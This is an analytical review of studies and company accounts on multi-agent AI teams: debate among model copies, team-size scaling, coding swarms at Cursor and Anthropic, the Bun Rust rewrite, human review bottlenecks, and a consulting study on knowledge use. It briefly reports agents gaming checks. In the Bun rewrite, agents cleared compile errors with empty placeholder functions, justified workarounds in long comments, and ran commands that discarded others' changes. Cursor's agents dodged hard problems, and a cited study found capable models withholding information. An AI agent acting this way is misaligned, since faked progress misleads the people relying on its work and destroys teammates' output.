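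On the maths problems, debate gave a β of about 0 and a *c* of 0.57. The other conditions gave a β of about 0.25 and a *c* between 0.33 and 0.43. The formula then gives these effective numbers, using 0.33 for agents without real contact:

| Team size | With debate | Without real contact |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 16.8 |

The last row goes far beyond the experiment, which stopped at 30 agents. On the multiple-choice questions, teams hit a ceiling of about 1.2 with debate, but they also hit a ceiling without it. On the harder general-knowledge set, the copies agreed almost completely before any contact, so debate could hardly make them more alike.

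These numbers measure how varied the answers are, not how good they are. Thirty agents that all give the right answer have an effective number of one, even though their agreement is desirable. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore also measured how strongly the agents' successes and failures were correlated. By that measure, every condition had a fixed ceiling, including those without contact, as one would expect of copies that have learned the same false beliefs. On the maths problems, the varied answers were mostly different wrong numbers.

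Revising an answer raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, but seeing other agents' real answers changed the result by at most three points. On the maths problems, agents that saw irrelevant text did about as well as those that saw their own earlier answers. Most of the benefit attributed to debate among copies of one model therefore seems to come from thinking again, which a single agent can do alone.

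Bertalanič and Fortuna also offer an explanation of why debate makes agents agree. Suppose an agent with a minority answer has a fixed chance *a* of switching each time it sees an agent with the majority answer. If it sees *k* agents in each of *t* rounds, and most of them hold the majority answer, the share of the original disagreement that survives is roughly

(1 − *a*)ᵏᵗ

When *a* is 0.1, seeing four agents once leaves about 66 per cent of the disagreement, and so does seeing one agent in each of four rounds. In the experiments, arrangements with the same *kt* ended with nearly the same correlation. If this holds more generally, reducing how many other agents each copy sees won't preserve variety for long unless the number of rounds is also limited. The model assumes that the majority answer never changes and that no agent leaves it, so it describes conformity better than persuasion by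 good arguments.

The formula fitted all 44 combinations of model, task and condition with an *R*² above 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted the effective number divided by team size, which falls in much the same way for any team that hits a ceiling. In a harder test, they fitted the formula to teams of up to five and used it to predict results for teams of up to 30. Its average error was at most 12 per cent, compared with at least 31 and 68 per cent for the two alternative formulas they tried.

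### Adding copies to a conversation

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight copies of a model discuss a question for three rounds. The agents spoke in turn, each reading everything that had come before, and the first agent then gave the final answer. The amount of reading grows faster than the number of agents. If each agent reads every earlier message before writing, a single agent does three readings in total, while eight agents write 24 messages and do 276 readings.

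Small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, did worse as more copies joined the group. For models about ten times as large, accuracy often rose with the first few copies and then fell. Long conversations alone can confuse a model, so Li and colleagues repeated the test with filler text that made every conversation equally long. In the repeat, the larger Qwen model scored 61 per cent on abstract algebra with two agents, 73 with four and 65 with eight, so length alone doesn't seem to cause the fall.

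But those percentages represent 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51, from 17 questions each asked three times. A difference of four answers is weak evidence for a peak at four agents. The general rule that performance rises and then falls is also partly true by definition, because Li and colleagues apply it only to models for which at least two group sizes match or beat a single agent.

One question was about Aristotle's concept of acting against one's better judgement. With two or three agents, one gave the correct explanation and the discussion stayed on the subject. With four or five, the agents began to apologise to and praise one another, and some confused the concept with the Greek term for self-control. With eight, so many repeated the correct answer that it still won. Accuracy in philosophy therefore fell and then partly recovered as the group grew, the reverse of the general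 rule.

Li and colleagues also let the agents talk in a freer group chat, using a system called AutoGen. Accuracy in abstract algebra reached 75 per cent with four or five agents and dropped to 50 with six. In philosophy it fell from 94 per cent with two agents to 87 with eight. On hard competition maths, a single agent that reasoned step by step did far better than the sequential groups.

### Is eight the best number?

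In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) looked for the best team size in a task closer to the one Brooks managed. Teams of one to 32 agents built eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. They kept the roles, instructions and model settings the same. For most of the applications, teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent.

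Eight was the best team size only when measured by tokens per agent. The total number of tokens rose with every increase in team size. If one agent working alone uses 100,000 tokens and each agent in a team of eight uses 30,000, the team uses fewer tokens per agent but 240,000 in total. Adding an idle agent would also lower the average. Wu and colleagues didn't report how good the applications were at each team size, so we can't tell whether the larger teams built anything better.

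They did measure quality in a second experiment. Its team was modelled on Brooks's description of programmers organised like a surgical team, with specialists in fixed roles and limited contact between them. A coordinator assigned the work and combined the results. On five applications, the team completed 85.7 per cent of the required features, while Claude Code, a coding tool used as the single-agent comparison, completed 82.0 per cent. Both used about 7,400 tokens on average. The team took about a third longer, though most of the difference came from one application. A well-organised team was therefore about as good as one agent when both used nearly the same amount of computation.

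This is close to what Kim and colleagues found in software repair, where three of the four arrangements lost 2 to 5 per cent. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a clearer loss, with two models doing worse together than one alone.

The studies don't agree on a best size. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while groups of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro under an orchestrator gained little beyond five. They nevertheless argue that a fixed budget becomes too thin beyond three or four agents, because the number of turns grows faster than the group. Their formula for *n* agents is

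turns = 2.72(*n* + 0.5)¹·⁷²⁴

which gives about 157 turns for ten agents. The disagreement isn't surprising, since a best size depends on the model, the task, the organisation and whether one counts accuracy or tokens.

### Do different models make better teams?

Bertalanič and Fortuna got past the fixed ceiling on a team's effective size only by mixing models from different developers, not by changing how agents communicated. Their mixed teams had equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents of similar size.

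Kim and colleagues found that on web research, groups that mixed stronger and weaker models and had an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than groups made up only of the stronger model. Mixed groups that debated scored two points higher, which Kim and colleagues mostly attribute to the stronger members.

Much of this conflict comes from differences in what the studies mixed and measured. Most of Kim and colleagues' groups combined a strong model with a weak one from the same developer, which lowers the average ability while adding little variety. Bertalanič and Fortuna mixed models of similar ability. The ceiling they escaped was on independent information, and more of that needn't raise accuracy to the same extent. But this doesn't explain why a Gemini 2.5 Pro orchestrator with GPT-5 agents under it scored 20 points below its single-model comparison, since both models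 were strong and came from different developers. Different models may need to learn how to work together, or the orchestrator may have used its agents badly.

Some groups also fail because their members don't share what they know. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports an experiment in which agents could help one another without losing anything themselves and were told to maximise the group's revenue. Groups of OpenAI's o3 model achieved only 17 per cent of the best possible result, while groups of the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 per cent. The researchers automated one side of the communication to separate inability from unwillingness, and found that several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Explicit rules for communicating roughly doubled the performance of the less competent models, and small rewards for sharing helped the uncooperative ones. Giving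 agents the same goal, as Genewein and colleagues imagine for copies of one system, may therefore not be enough to make them cooperate.

### Two million agents without a plan

In all these groups, a designer decided who would talk to whom. Moltbook, a network of more than two million agents, had no such designer. *Superminds Test* examined whether agents there would organise themselves, by posting tasks as if from ordinary members and waiting for replies. The test did not equalise computation, because an agent that ignores a post does no work on it.

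The experiment began with 2,158 very hard questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. More than 98 per cent received no comment. If these are counted as failures, the network answered about 0.1 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 7.0 per cent for GPT-5.2 alone and 15.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Among the 35 posts with comments, three discussions as a whole reached the right answer. GPT-5.2 answered five of the same questions correctly in one run and three in another, so the network wasn't clearly worse than that model when its members responded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered six or seven correctly. The researchers also removed explicit answers from the discussions and gave them to nine models as extra material. Three models then did better, five did worse and one stayed the same. About three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant.

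An easier task tested whether agents could combine information from several others. The researchers posted 103 school maths problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments. Agents ignored 93 of the problems. They made 12 attempts at the other ten, and 11 were right, so they could combine the facts when they tried.

In the simplest task, each agent was to read the last number in a thread and post the next one. Of 50 threads, 35 received no reply. The other 15 received 17 comments in total. Six of these continued the count correctly, and most of the rest were off-topic or spam.

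## What large groups of AI agents have built and where they stalled

Most agents on Moltbook ignored one another, but agents sometimes organise themselves. According to the evaluation organisation METR, hundreds did so without instructions in an OpenAI test in July 2026. Companies that want a group of agents to finish a large job usually decide in advance how the agents will divide the work. Several have published accounts of such projects, but their own staff wrote them and chose which projects to cover, so failures are probably under-represented. None of the accounts compares the group with a single agent that used the same amount of computation.

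### Searching the web in parallel

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system that answers questions by searching the web. A lead agent coordinates several subagents, which don't communicate with each other. Each subagent keeps its own record of what it has read and sends a condensed version to the lead agent. At the end, another agent matches the claims in the system's report to their sources.

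On Anthropic's internal test, a group with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone. If the single agent had scored 40 per cent, the group would have scored about 76. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group found the right answers by dividing the search among its subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

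Groups also use far more computation than single agents, so better organisation can't account for all of this gain. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a group uses about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. On a public test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that groups work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on a problem. A single agent can't always use as many, because it can process only a limited amount of text at once.

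Early versions of Anthropic's system divided the work badly. Some lead agents created 50 subagents for a simple question. When one lead agent gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both studied supply chains in 2025. Anthropic then told lead agents to give each subagent an objective, a format for its answer and clear boundaries. It also added rules for how many subagents to use, such as one for a simple fact and more than ten for complex research.

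An AI judge scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and quality of sources, but people still caught faults it missed, such as early agents choosing websites designed to rank highly in search results over academic papers. The lead agent still had to wait for every subagent in a batch, so one slow search could hold up the whole group. Anthropic thought most coding was a poor fit for groups of agents, because its parts depend on one another more than separate searches do.

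### From a shared task list to planners

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tried using groups of AI agents for coding projects that would normally take a human team months. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes how the company's first arrangement failed.

The agents had equal status and used a shared file to see what others were doing and to claim tasks. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents couldn't claim the same task. Some agents kept the lock too long or forgot to release it, and others failed while holding it. Even when the locks worked, agents spent most of their time waiting, and twenty agents did only as much work as two or three.

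If waiting caused all of this loss, *a* in Gunther's formula would be between about 0.3 and 0.47. At those values, no number of agents could produce more than about 3.4 times the output of one.

Cursor then replaced the locks with a system in which agents could read the file at any time, and an attempt to change it failed only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but no agent took responsibility for the hard problems. The agents avoided them, made small, safe changes instead, and worked for long periods without making progress.

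Giving the agents different jobs solved most of these problems. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could create more planners for particular areas. Each worker took a task, completed it and added its changes to the shared code without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started afresh.

With this arrangement, hundreds of agents worked on a web browser at the same time and wrote more than a million lines of code in close to a week, with few conflicts between their changes. But line count is a poor measure of success, and Cursor's chief executive said only that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). In another project, agents spent over three weeks moving part of Cursor's own code to a different framework. The result passed early automatic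 checks but still needed careful review.

Cursor also tried an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts between changes. It created more bottlenecks than it removed, and the workers could resolve conflicts themselves. The hierarchy helped divide the work, but a single checker at the end made the agents queue again. Lin thought better instructions mattered more than the choice of model, but he doesn't separate their effect from that of the new roles.

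### Sixteen agents and one bug

Locks don't always stall a group. In February 2026, Carlini reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 agents at Anthropic had used them successfully while writing a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The compiler had about 100,000 lines and took two weeks and just under $20,000 of computation.

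The group had no orchestrator. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by putting a small lock file, named after the task, in a shared folder. When it finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's and removed the file. Each lock covered only one task, so an agent that held one for hours didn't stop the others from claiming different tasks. This is probably why the group avoided Cursor's problem.

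Automatic tests checked the results. While many tests were failing, the work was easy to divide, because each agent could fix a different one. Once the compiler passed 99 per cent of the tests, each agent tried to get it to compile a different small program. Then they tried to compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, which was effectively one enormous test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 agents didn't help.

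The agents were copies of one model facing the same failure, and they all made the same choice. To give them separate problems to work on, Carlini used GCC, an established compiler that could already compile the kernel. Each agent compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, the problem lay outside that selection. If it didn't, the agent gave some of the selected files back to GCC to narrow down the cause.

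For example, suppose that 100 of the kernel's files expose bugs and each agent tries the new compiler on a random 1 per cent of all files. Each agent then gets one of these 100 files on average, and any two agents have about a 1 per cent chance of getting the same one. The bugs were not completely separate, though, because some pairs of files worked individually but failed together, and finding those took further tests. The kernel was nearly decomposable, in Simon's term, once Carlini could test its parts separately.

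This remedy required a compiler that already worked. On an unsolved problem, a group of copies could all get stuck at the same obstacle because they would have no reference solution to help divide their work.

The finished compiler could build a working version of Linux for three types of processor, but the programs it produced were less efficient than those GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off. The compiler also relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. When the agents added features or fixed bugs, they often broke something that had worked. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations and concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of what its model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do. The previous model had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. This suggests that each agent's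 ability mattered a lot, although Carlini doesn't report trying a different number of agents.

*The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises a review by Chris Lattner, an outside expert known for the LLVM and Clang compiler projects. Lattner was generally impressed, and thought that design and stewardship become more important when AI automates coding.

### Moving half a million lines to another language

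Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and works at Anthropic, supervised the agents alone for 11 days in May 2026. Up to about 64 agents worked at once. The computation would have cost about $165,000 at normal prices, and Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

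Sumner began by spending about three hours with Claude deciding how patterns in Zig should look in Rust, which produced a written guide. Agents then added a second document on how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Because all the agents followed the same two documents, they could translate files separately and still produce code that fitted together. Sumner tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

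He organised the work into about 50 workflows, each repeating one kind of job, such as translating files or fixing failed tests. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case they found code that looked plausible and compiled but would have freed the same memory twice. Withholding the author's reasoning can make a reviewer less likely to repeat the author's mistakes, except those that both copies of the model learned in training.

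The first full run went wrong after about two minutes because the agents shared one working copy of the code, and some used commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished changes. The disk was too small to give every agent its own copy. Sumner banned the commands and split the agents among four copies, 16 to each.

When the agents later tried to compile the translated code, they found about 16,000 errors. The workflow listed the errors for each part of the program and divided them among the agents. Some agents got rid of their errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders, and others wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

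Bun already had a test suite that worked whichever language Bun was written in, with more than a million checks. Sumner accepted the translation once it passed every test on six platforms. It still had 19 known bugs that the Zig version didn't have, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For instance, one necessary step was inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished programs, so the step ran during development but not in the finished program.

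The result is in use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun.

Sumner did more than "one supervising engineer" might suggest. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output, looked for recurring mistakes and changed the workflows to prevent them. He also read much of the code, comparing the two versions side by side.

The compiler and Bun projects both had thorough automatic tests and an existing program that did the same job. They were therefore close to the ideal case for a collective, in which members can work separately and reliably recognise a right answer. Much ordinary software work lacks such tests, so somebody has to judge whether a change is correct and worth having.

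### The queue for human review

In June 2025, the technology chief of a software company gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged each month, with the help of AI. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

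| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target after ten months. The increase doesn't seem to come from splitting the same work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. But AI may not account for all of it. He and colleagues' main estimate, which compares developers within the same months, is that AI raised output by about 46 per cent at the level of use in April 2026. Two other methods put the average effect of adopting AI at only 14 and 18 per cent, and neither estimate was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

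Human review became the bottleneck, as it does for Gunther's programmers, who all wait for the same reviewer. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The company let many changes skip the queue by relying on automated review and, towards the end, automatic approval. On these figures, roughly nine times as many pull requests as before received no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

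The company kept merging most of its pull requests, so the shortage of reviewers mainly meant that people checked the code less closely. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but only weak evidence about slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. The company had many new projects and an unlimited budget for AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

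Public AI projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the code repositories of 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI. The review rate for those with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when results were weighted by contributor. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30 per cent. But it was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use by this group, so agents can't explain the whole difference.

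### More code, few more releases

A merged change isn't yet a product that anyone uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the process further with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table gives the estimated output after adopting autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents, relative to no AI tools:

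| Measure | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Developers saved 180 per cent more sets of changes but released only 30 per cent more software. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, is only 0.25. For a single stage in which both inputs have equal weight, this gives

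output = 1 / ∛(½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)

where *C* is the amount of code and *H* the amount of human effort, both relative to their starting levels. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by about 21 per cent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are illustrative, but they show how an unchanged human step can absorb almost all of a large gain at an earlier step.

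Demirer and colleagues infer from the shrinking gains between stages that the bottlenecks are the human work of reviewing pull requests and launching software. But releases would also lag if much of the extra code did little. Their data come mainly from public projects, whereas He and colleagues observed the queue directly inside one company. Together, the studies make a shortage of human judgement the most likely explanation for the lag. Agents that could reliably do more of the reviewing and releasing would ease that shortage.

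The gains shrink again when software reaches its users. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four large marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the marketplaces. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. If discovery is the obstacle, the limit is attention, as Goetz thought it was for scientists.

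## When documents and expert advice cost consultants their bids

Using other people's knowledge takes time, as reviewing their work does. Someone in a large organisation can draw on far more knowledge than one person could hold, but has to find it first. An integrated mind that already held all of it wouldn't need to search. In *When Using Knowledge Can Hurt Performance*, Haas and Hansen (2005) studied whether documents and expert advice helped teams at a large American consulting firm win contracts. Each bid ended in a clear win or loss.

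Haas and Hansen studied two kinds of knowledge that consulting teams got from outside the team. Codified knowledge came from documents in the firm's electronic databases, and personal knowledge came from asking colleagues for advice. The teams that used more documents were less likely to win their bids, although it seems that neither kind of knowledge should do any harm, since a team can ignore whatever it finds useless.

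### The firm and its bids

Haas and Hansen give the firm the pseudonym Centra Consulting. It had more than 10,000 consultants in over 100 offices and sold services such as business strategy and software installation. By the time of the study in the late 1990s, it had spent heavily on databases of market analyses, slides from earlier projects, standard prices and best practices. Consultants also routinely called colleagues for advice.

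For each new contract, Centra put together a temporary sales team, which usually spent one to three months preparing a proposal. Haas and Hansen picked 259 recent bids at random and surveyed the team leaders, 191 of whom replied. They dropped nine bids whose outcome they couldn't determine. Of the remaining 182, Centra had won 112 and lost 70.

Centra was the only bidder for 80 of these contracts and won 84 per cent of them. It competed against one to nine other firms for the other 102 and won 45, or 44 per cent. The main test uses only the 102 competitive bids.

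Haas and Hansen asked the leaders to rate, from 1 to 7, how many documents their team had consulted for each part of the proposal and for the proposal as a whole, then averaged the ratings. To measure advice, they asked how many colleagues from outside the team had helped and for roughly how long. Two people who each gave 6 to 10 hours, for example, counted as 16 hours of advice. Competitive bids averaged 119 hours of advice, and the most any received was 400. Leaders also rated, from 1 to 7, how much experience the team already had with the proposed solution and methods.

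### How extra knowledge could do harm

Haas and Hansen proposed two explanations in advance. One is that searching takes time the team needs for the proposal. The team has to find documents, judge their quality and adapt them to the client. To get advice, it has to find the right colleagues, persuade them to help and wait for their replies.

A team that is new to the subject may learn enough from documents to make up for the time spent finding and reading them. Suppose that takes 40 hours. If the documents save a new team 100 hours of basic research, the team gains 60 hours. A team that already knows the market might save only 10 hours, and so lose 30.

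The other explanation is that reused material makes a proposal resemble its rivals. People simplify and generalise what they know when they write it down for others. Competing firms probably also have similar documents, because they imitate one another or write up the same lessons independently. A team that relies on such documents may produce what Haas and Hansen call a "cookie-cutter" solution.

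The risk of resembling a rival grows with the number of rivals. If each rival had an independent 30 per cent chance of submitting something similar, a team with six rivals would have an 88 per cent chance of facing at least one similar proposal.

Haas and Hansen expected advice to have the opposite effect, helping a team more when it had many rivals. Colleagues can fit their advice to the client and share knowledge that nobody has written down. They can also come to the final presentation, which may impress a client who finds it hard to judge the proposal itself.

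### Results

Haas and Hansen used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of winning while holding the others constant. The odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a team with an 80 per cent chance has odds of 4.

Consultants who used more documents were less likely to win their bids, and expert advice had no clear overall effect. The researchers had predicted that both would help on average. They also tested whether documents helped up to a point and did harm only beyond it, but found no evidence of this.

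The harm associated with documents was greater when teams were more experienced and when they had more rivals. The difference by experience is less certain because it was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. Advice also did worse when teams were more experienced, but it did better when they had more rivals.

The text of the paper misstates where advice stops helping. For a team with an average number of rivals, the estimated effect of advice is

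1.08 − 1.78*E*

where *E* is the team's experience, measured in standard deviations above the average. Haas and Hansen write that advice had a net benefit for teams 0.6 standard deviations below average. But the expression stays positive until *E* reaches 0.6 *above* average, or about 5.5 on the seven-point scale. By their own estimates, then, advice helped most teams and harmed only the clearly experienced ones. For a team of exactly average experience, the estimated benefit of 1.08 was not statistically significant.

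Their sentence about advice and rivals has a similar slip. It implies that advice becomes harmful as the number of rivals grows, but the coefficients imply the reverse. For a team of average experience, advice was slightly harmful against one rival and helpful against two or more.

### Four combinations of experience and competition

Haas and Hansen also plotted the effects for teams with high or low experience and many or few rivals, setting each 1.5 standard deviations from the average. For the number of rivals, the low value works out at slightly less than zero, which is impossible. If we use one rival instead, all the effects keep the same direction:

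| Team's experience | One rival | Six rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Low (2.9 out of 7) | Documents and advice both helped | Documents harmed, advice helped |
| High (6.6 out of 7) | Documents and advice both harmed | Documents harmed, advice helped slightly |

An inexperienced team with one rival has a lot to learn and less need to stand out, so it can gain from both documents and colleagues. With six rivals, documents are likely to make its proposal look like somebody else's, even though it still has a lot to learn. An experienced team with one rival gains little from either source and loses the time it spends searching. With six rivals, colleagues may still help it stand out.

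Documents helped in only one of the four cases. The estimates imply that documents helped teams with an experience score below about 4.1 when there was one rival, but hurt every team in the sample, even the least experienced, when there were three or more.

This pattern fits both explanations well, but Haas and Hansen inferred the teams' lost time and the similarity of their proposals from which teams won, without measuring either.

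### How large was the effect?

For documents, the paper gives this equation:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(−3.71*D* + 1.70*E* − 1.35*DE*))

*D* is the team's use of documents and *E* is its experience, both measured in standard deviations from the average. One standard deviation of document use is 1.35 points on the seven-point scale.

Although *p* stands for the chance of winning, the equation doesn't give real win rates because it leaves out the model's other terms, such as the leader's sales record and the size of the team. For a team with average experience and average document use, it gives exactly 50 per cent only because every remaining term is zero.

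We can still use it to calculate how the odds change, because the missing terms stay the same when only document use changes. If *D* rises by one, the exponent in the odds changes by −3.71 − 1.35*E*. With an average number of rivals, this gives:

| Team's experience | Change in exponent | Odds of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations below average | −1.01 | divided by 2.7 |
| One below | −2.36 | divided by 11 |
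| Average | −3.71 | divided by 41 |
| One above | −5.06 | divided by 158 |

For a team of average experience, an 80 per cent chance of winning would fall to about 9 per cent. It is hard to believe that consulting somewhat more documents could do this. The estimates for the extreme cases are even less plausible. For an experienced team with six rivals, the same increase in documents would divide the odds by more than 40,000.

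The most likely reason is that the model has too many predictors for the data. It fits 18 predictors to 96 of the 102 bids, because the other six had missing information. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome per predictor. Centra won at most 45 of these bids, or 2.5 per predictor. With so few cases, logistic regression tends to exaggerate effects.

The estimate of −3.71 is also very uncertain. Its standard error is 1.28, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from dividing the odds by about 3 to dividing them by about 500. In the simplest model that Haas and Hansen report, which leaves out the team's experience and the number of rivals, the coefficient for documents is −1.40. That divides the odds by 4, with an interval from 1.7 to 9, and would lower a team's chance of winning from 80 per cent to 50 per cent. Coefficients in this kind of model usually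 grow in size when researchers add other factors that affect the outcome, but a change this large is a reason for caution.

The raw figures are smaller still. Across the 102 competitive bids, document use had a correlation of −0.20 with winning, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in outcomes. That correlation implies that losing teams scored about half a point higher than winning teams on the document scale. Advice had a correlation of +0.21 with winning. The evidence that teams using more documents tended to lose is fairly good, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the evidence that it varied with experience and competition is tentative.

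### Did the documents cause the losses?

Teams may have searched for help because their bids were already going badly. Haas and Hansen tried to rule this out by controlling for the leader's sales record, the firm's overall experience in the area, the time available, and whether Centra or a competitor already worked for the client. They also controlled for how hard the necessary knowledge was to write down. Inexperience doesn't explain the result, because experienced teams used slightly more documents than inexperienced ones.

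But the researchers couldn't measure every kind of trouble, such as a client with an unusual problem or a team without a good idea. Unmeasured trouble could even explain the difference between experienced and inexperienced teams. New teams ask for help routinely, while experienced teams may ask mainly when something has gone wrong. Heavy use of documents and advice would then be a sign of trouble in experienced teams, even if it did them no harm.

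Haas and Hansen offer a different reason for experienced teams to search so much. Centra assessed consultants' use of its knowledge in their performance reviews, and team leaders routinely asked whether members had checked the databases, so some teams may have searched only because it was expected. If so, some of the variation in document use was unrelated to how well a bid was going, which makes it more likely that document use itself affected the outcome. The study doesn't show how much of the variation arose this way.

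The leaders also reported their own team's behaviour, often after they knew the result. A leader whose team had lost might exaggerate its use of documents in order to blame the firm's material. To discourage this, the survey asked about knowledge before it asked about the outcome, and about the amount of knowledge rather than its usefulness.

Haas and Hansen also compared 52 leaders who already knew they had lost with 18 whose bids were still open and later failed. The two groups reported almost the same average use of documents (4.17 and 4.08), which makes a large bias unlikely. But with such small groups, leaders who knew they had lost could still have overstated their use by up to about 0.8 points, more than the half-point difference between losing and winning teams.

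Haas and Hansen found no sign that inexperienced teams won by charging too little, which would have made experienced teams look worse than they were. Experienced teams that lost weren't significantly more likely to blame the price, and inexperienced teams that won weren't significantly more likely to have cut it. But the test of price cuts covered only 45 contracts, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

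The 102 competitive bids were also not a random sample of Centra's work, because clients were less likely to invite rivals if they had a close relationship with the team or if the bid would extend a current project. Haas and Hansen therefore estimated each bid's chance of becoming competitive and included that estimate in the main model, where it made no clear difference.

Together these checks make several simple alternative explanations less likely, but they don't establish that documents caused the losses. To establish that, researchers would have to randomly vary access to documents among similar teams.

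Hansen also simplified the story when he retold it in *When Internal Collaboration Is Bad for Your Company*, a 2009 article for managers. He writes that the more hours of help a team received, the worse it did. He describes the teams as experienced and adds that novices benefited. In the 2005 results, advice had no significant overall effect, and its raw correlation with winning was positive. His statement fits only the experienced teams, and not all of those when there were many rivals.

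### The team's own members

Each competitive bid had between one and ten people working on it full time, about four on average. Haas and Hansen found no sign of process loss in the larger teams and conclude that the chance of winning rose with size. Taken literally, their estimates form a U shape, with the lowest odds for teams of about four and better odds for both smaller and larger ones, but there were too few bids to tell whether this pattern is real. Even a team of ten is far too small to show the coordination problems of a large organisation.

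The firm's overall experience in an area seemed to help at first, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the model included the team's own experience. Haas and Hansen infer that a firm's total stock of knowledge explains less once researchers account for each team's situation. The evidence for this is weak, because the coefficient for the firm's experience fell only from 0.53 to 0.38, and the team's own experience had no statistically significant effect in that model either.

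### Time saved without better proposals

Haas and Hansen (2007), in *Different Knowledge, Different Benefits*, used the same 182 bids to examine what documents and advice contributed, this time focusing on quality instead of quantity. The leaders had rated how good the documents were, how much rework they needed, how experienced the advisers were, and how much effort the advisers made.

They had also rated three results: whether existing knowledge had saved the team time, whether the proposal was among the best they had seen in the firm, and whether the team had managed to convey the firm's strengths to the client. All the ratings were on seven-point scales. The table gives the estimated change in each result for a one-point change in each input:

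| Input | Time saved | Quality of proposal | Conveying strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better documents | +0.36 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| More rework of documents | −0.40 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| More experienced advisers | no clear effect | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| Less effort by advisers | no clear effect | −0.17 | no clear effect |

Good documents saved time, though they didn't directly improve the proposal. Experienced advisers made the proposal better but no faster to write. These benefits could disappear if the documents needed a lot of rework or the advisers made little effort.

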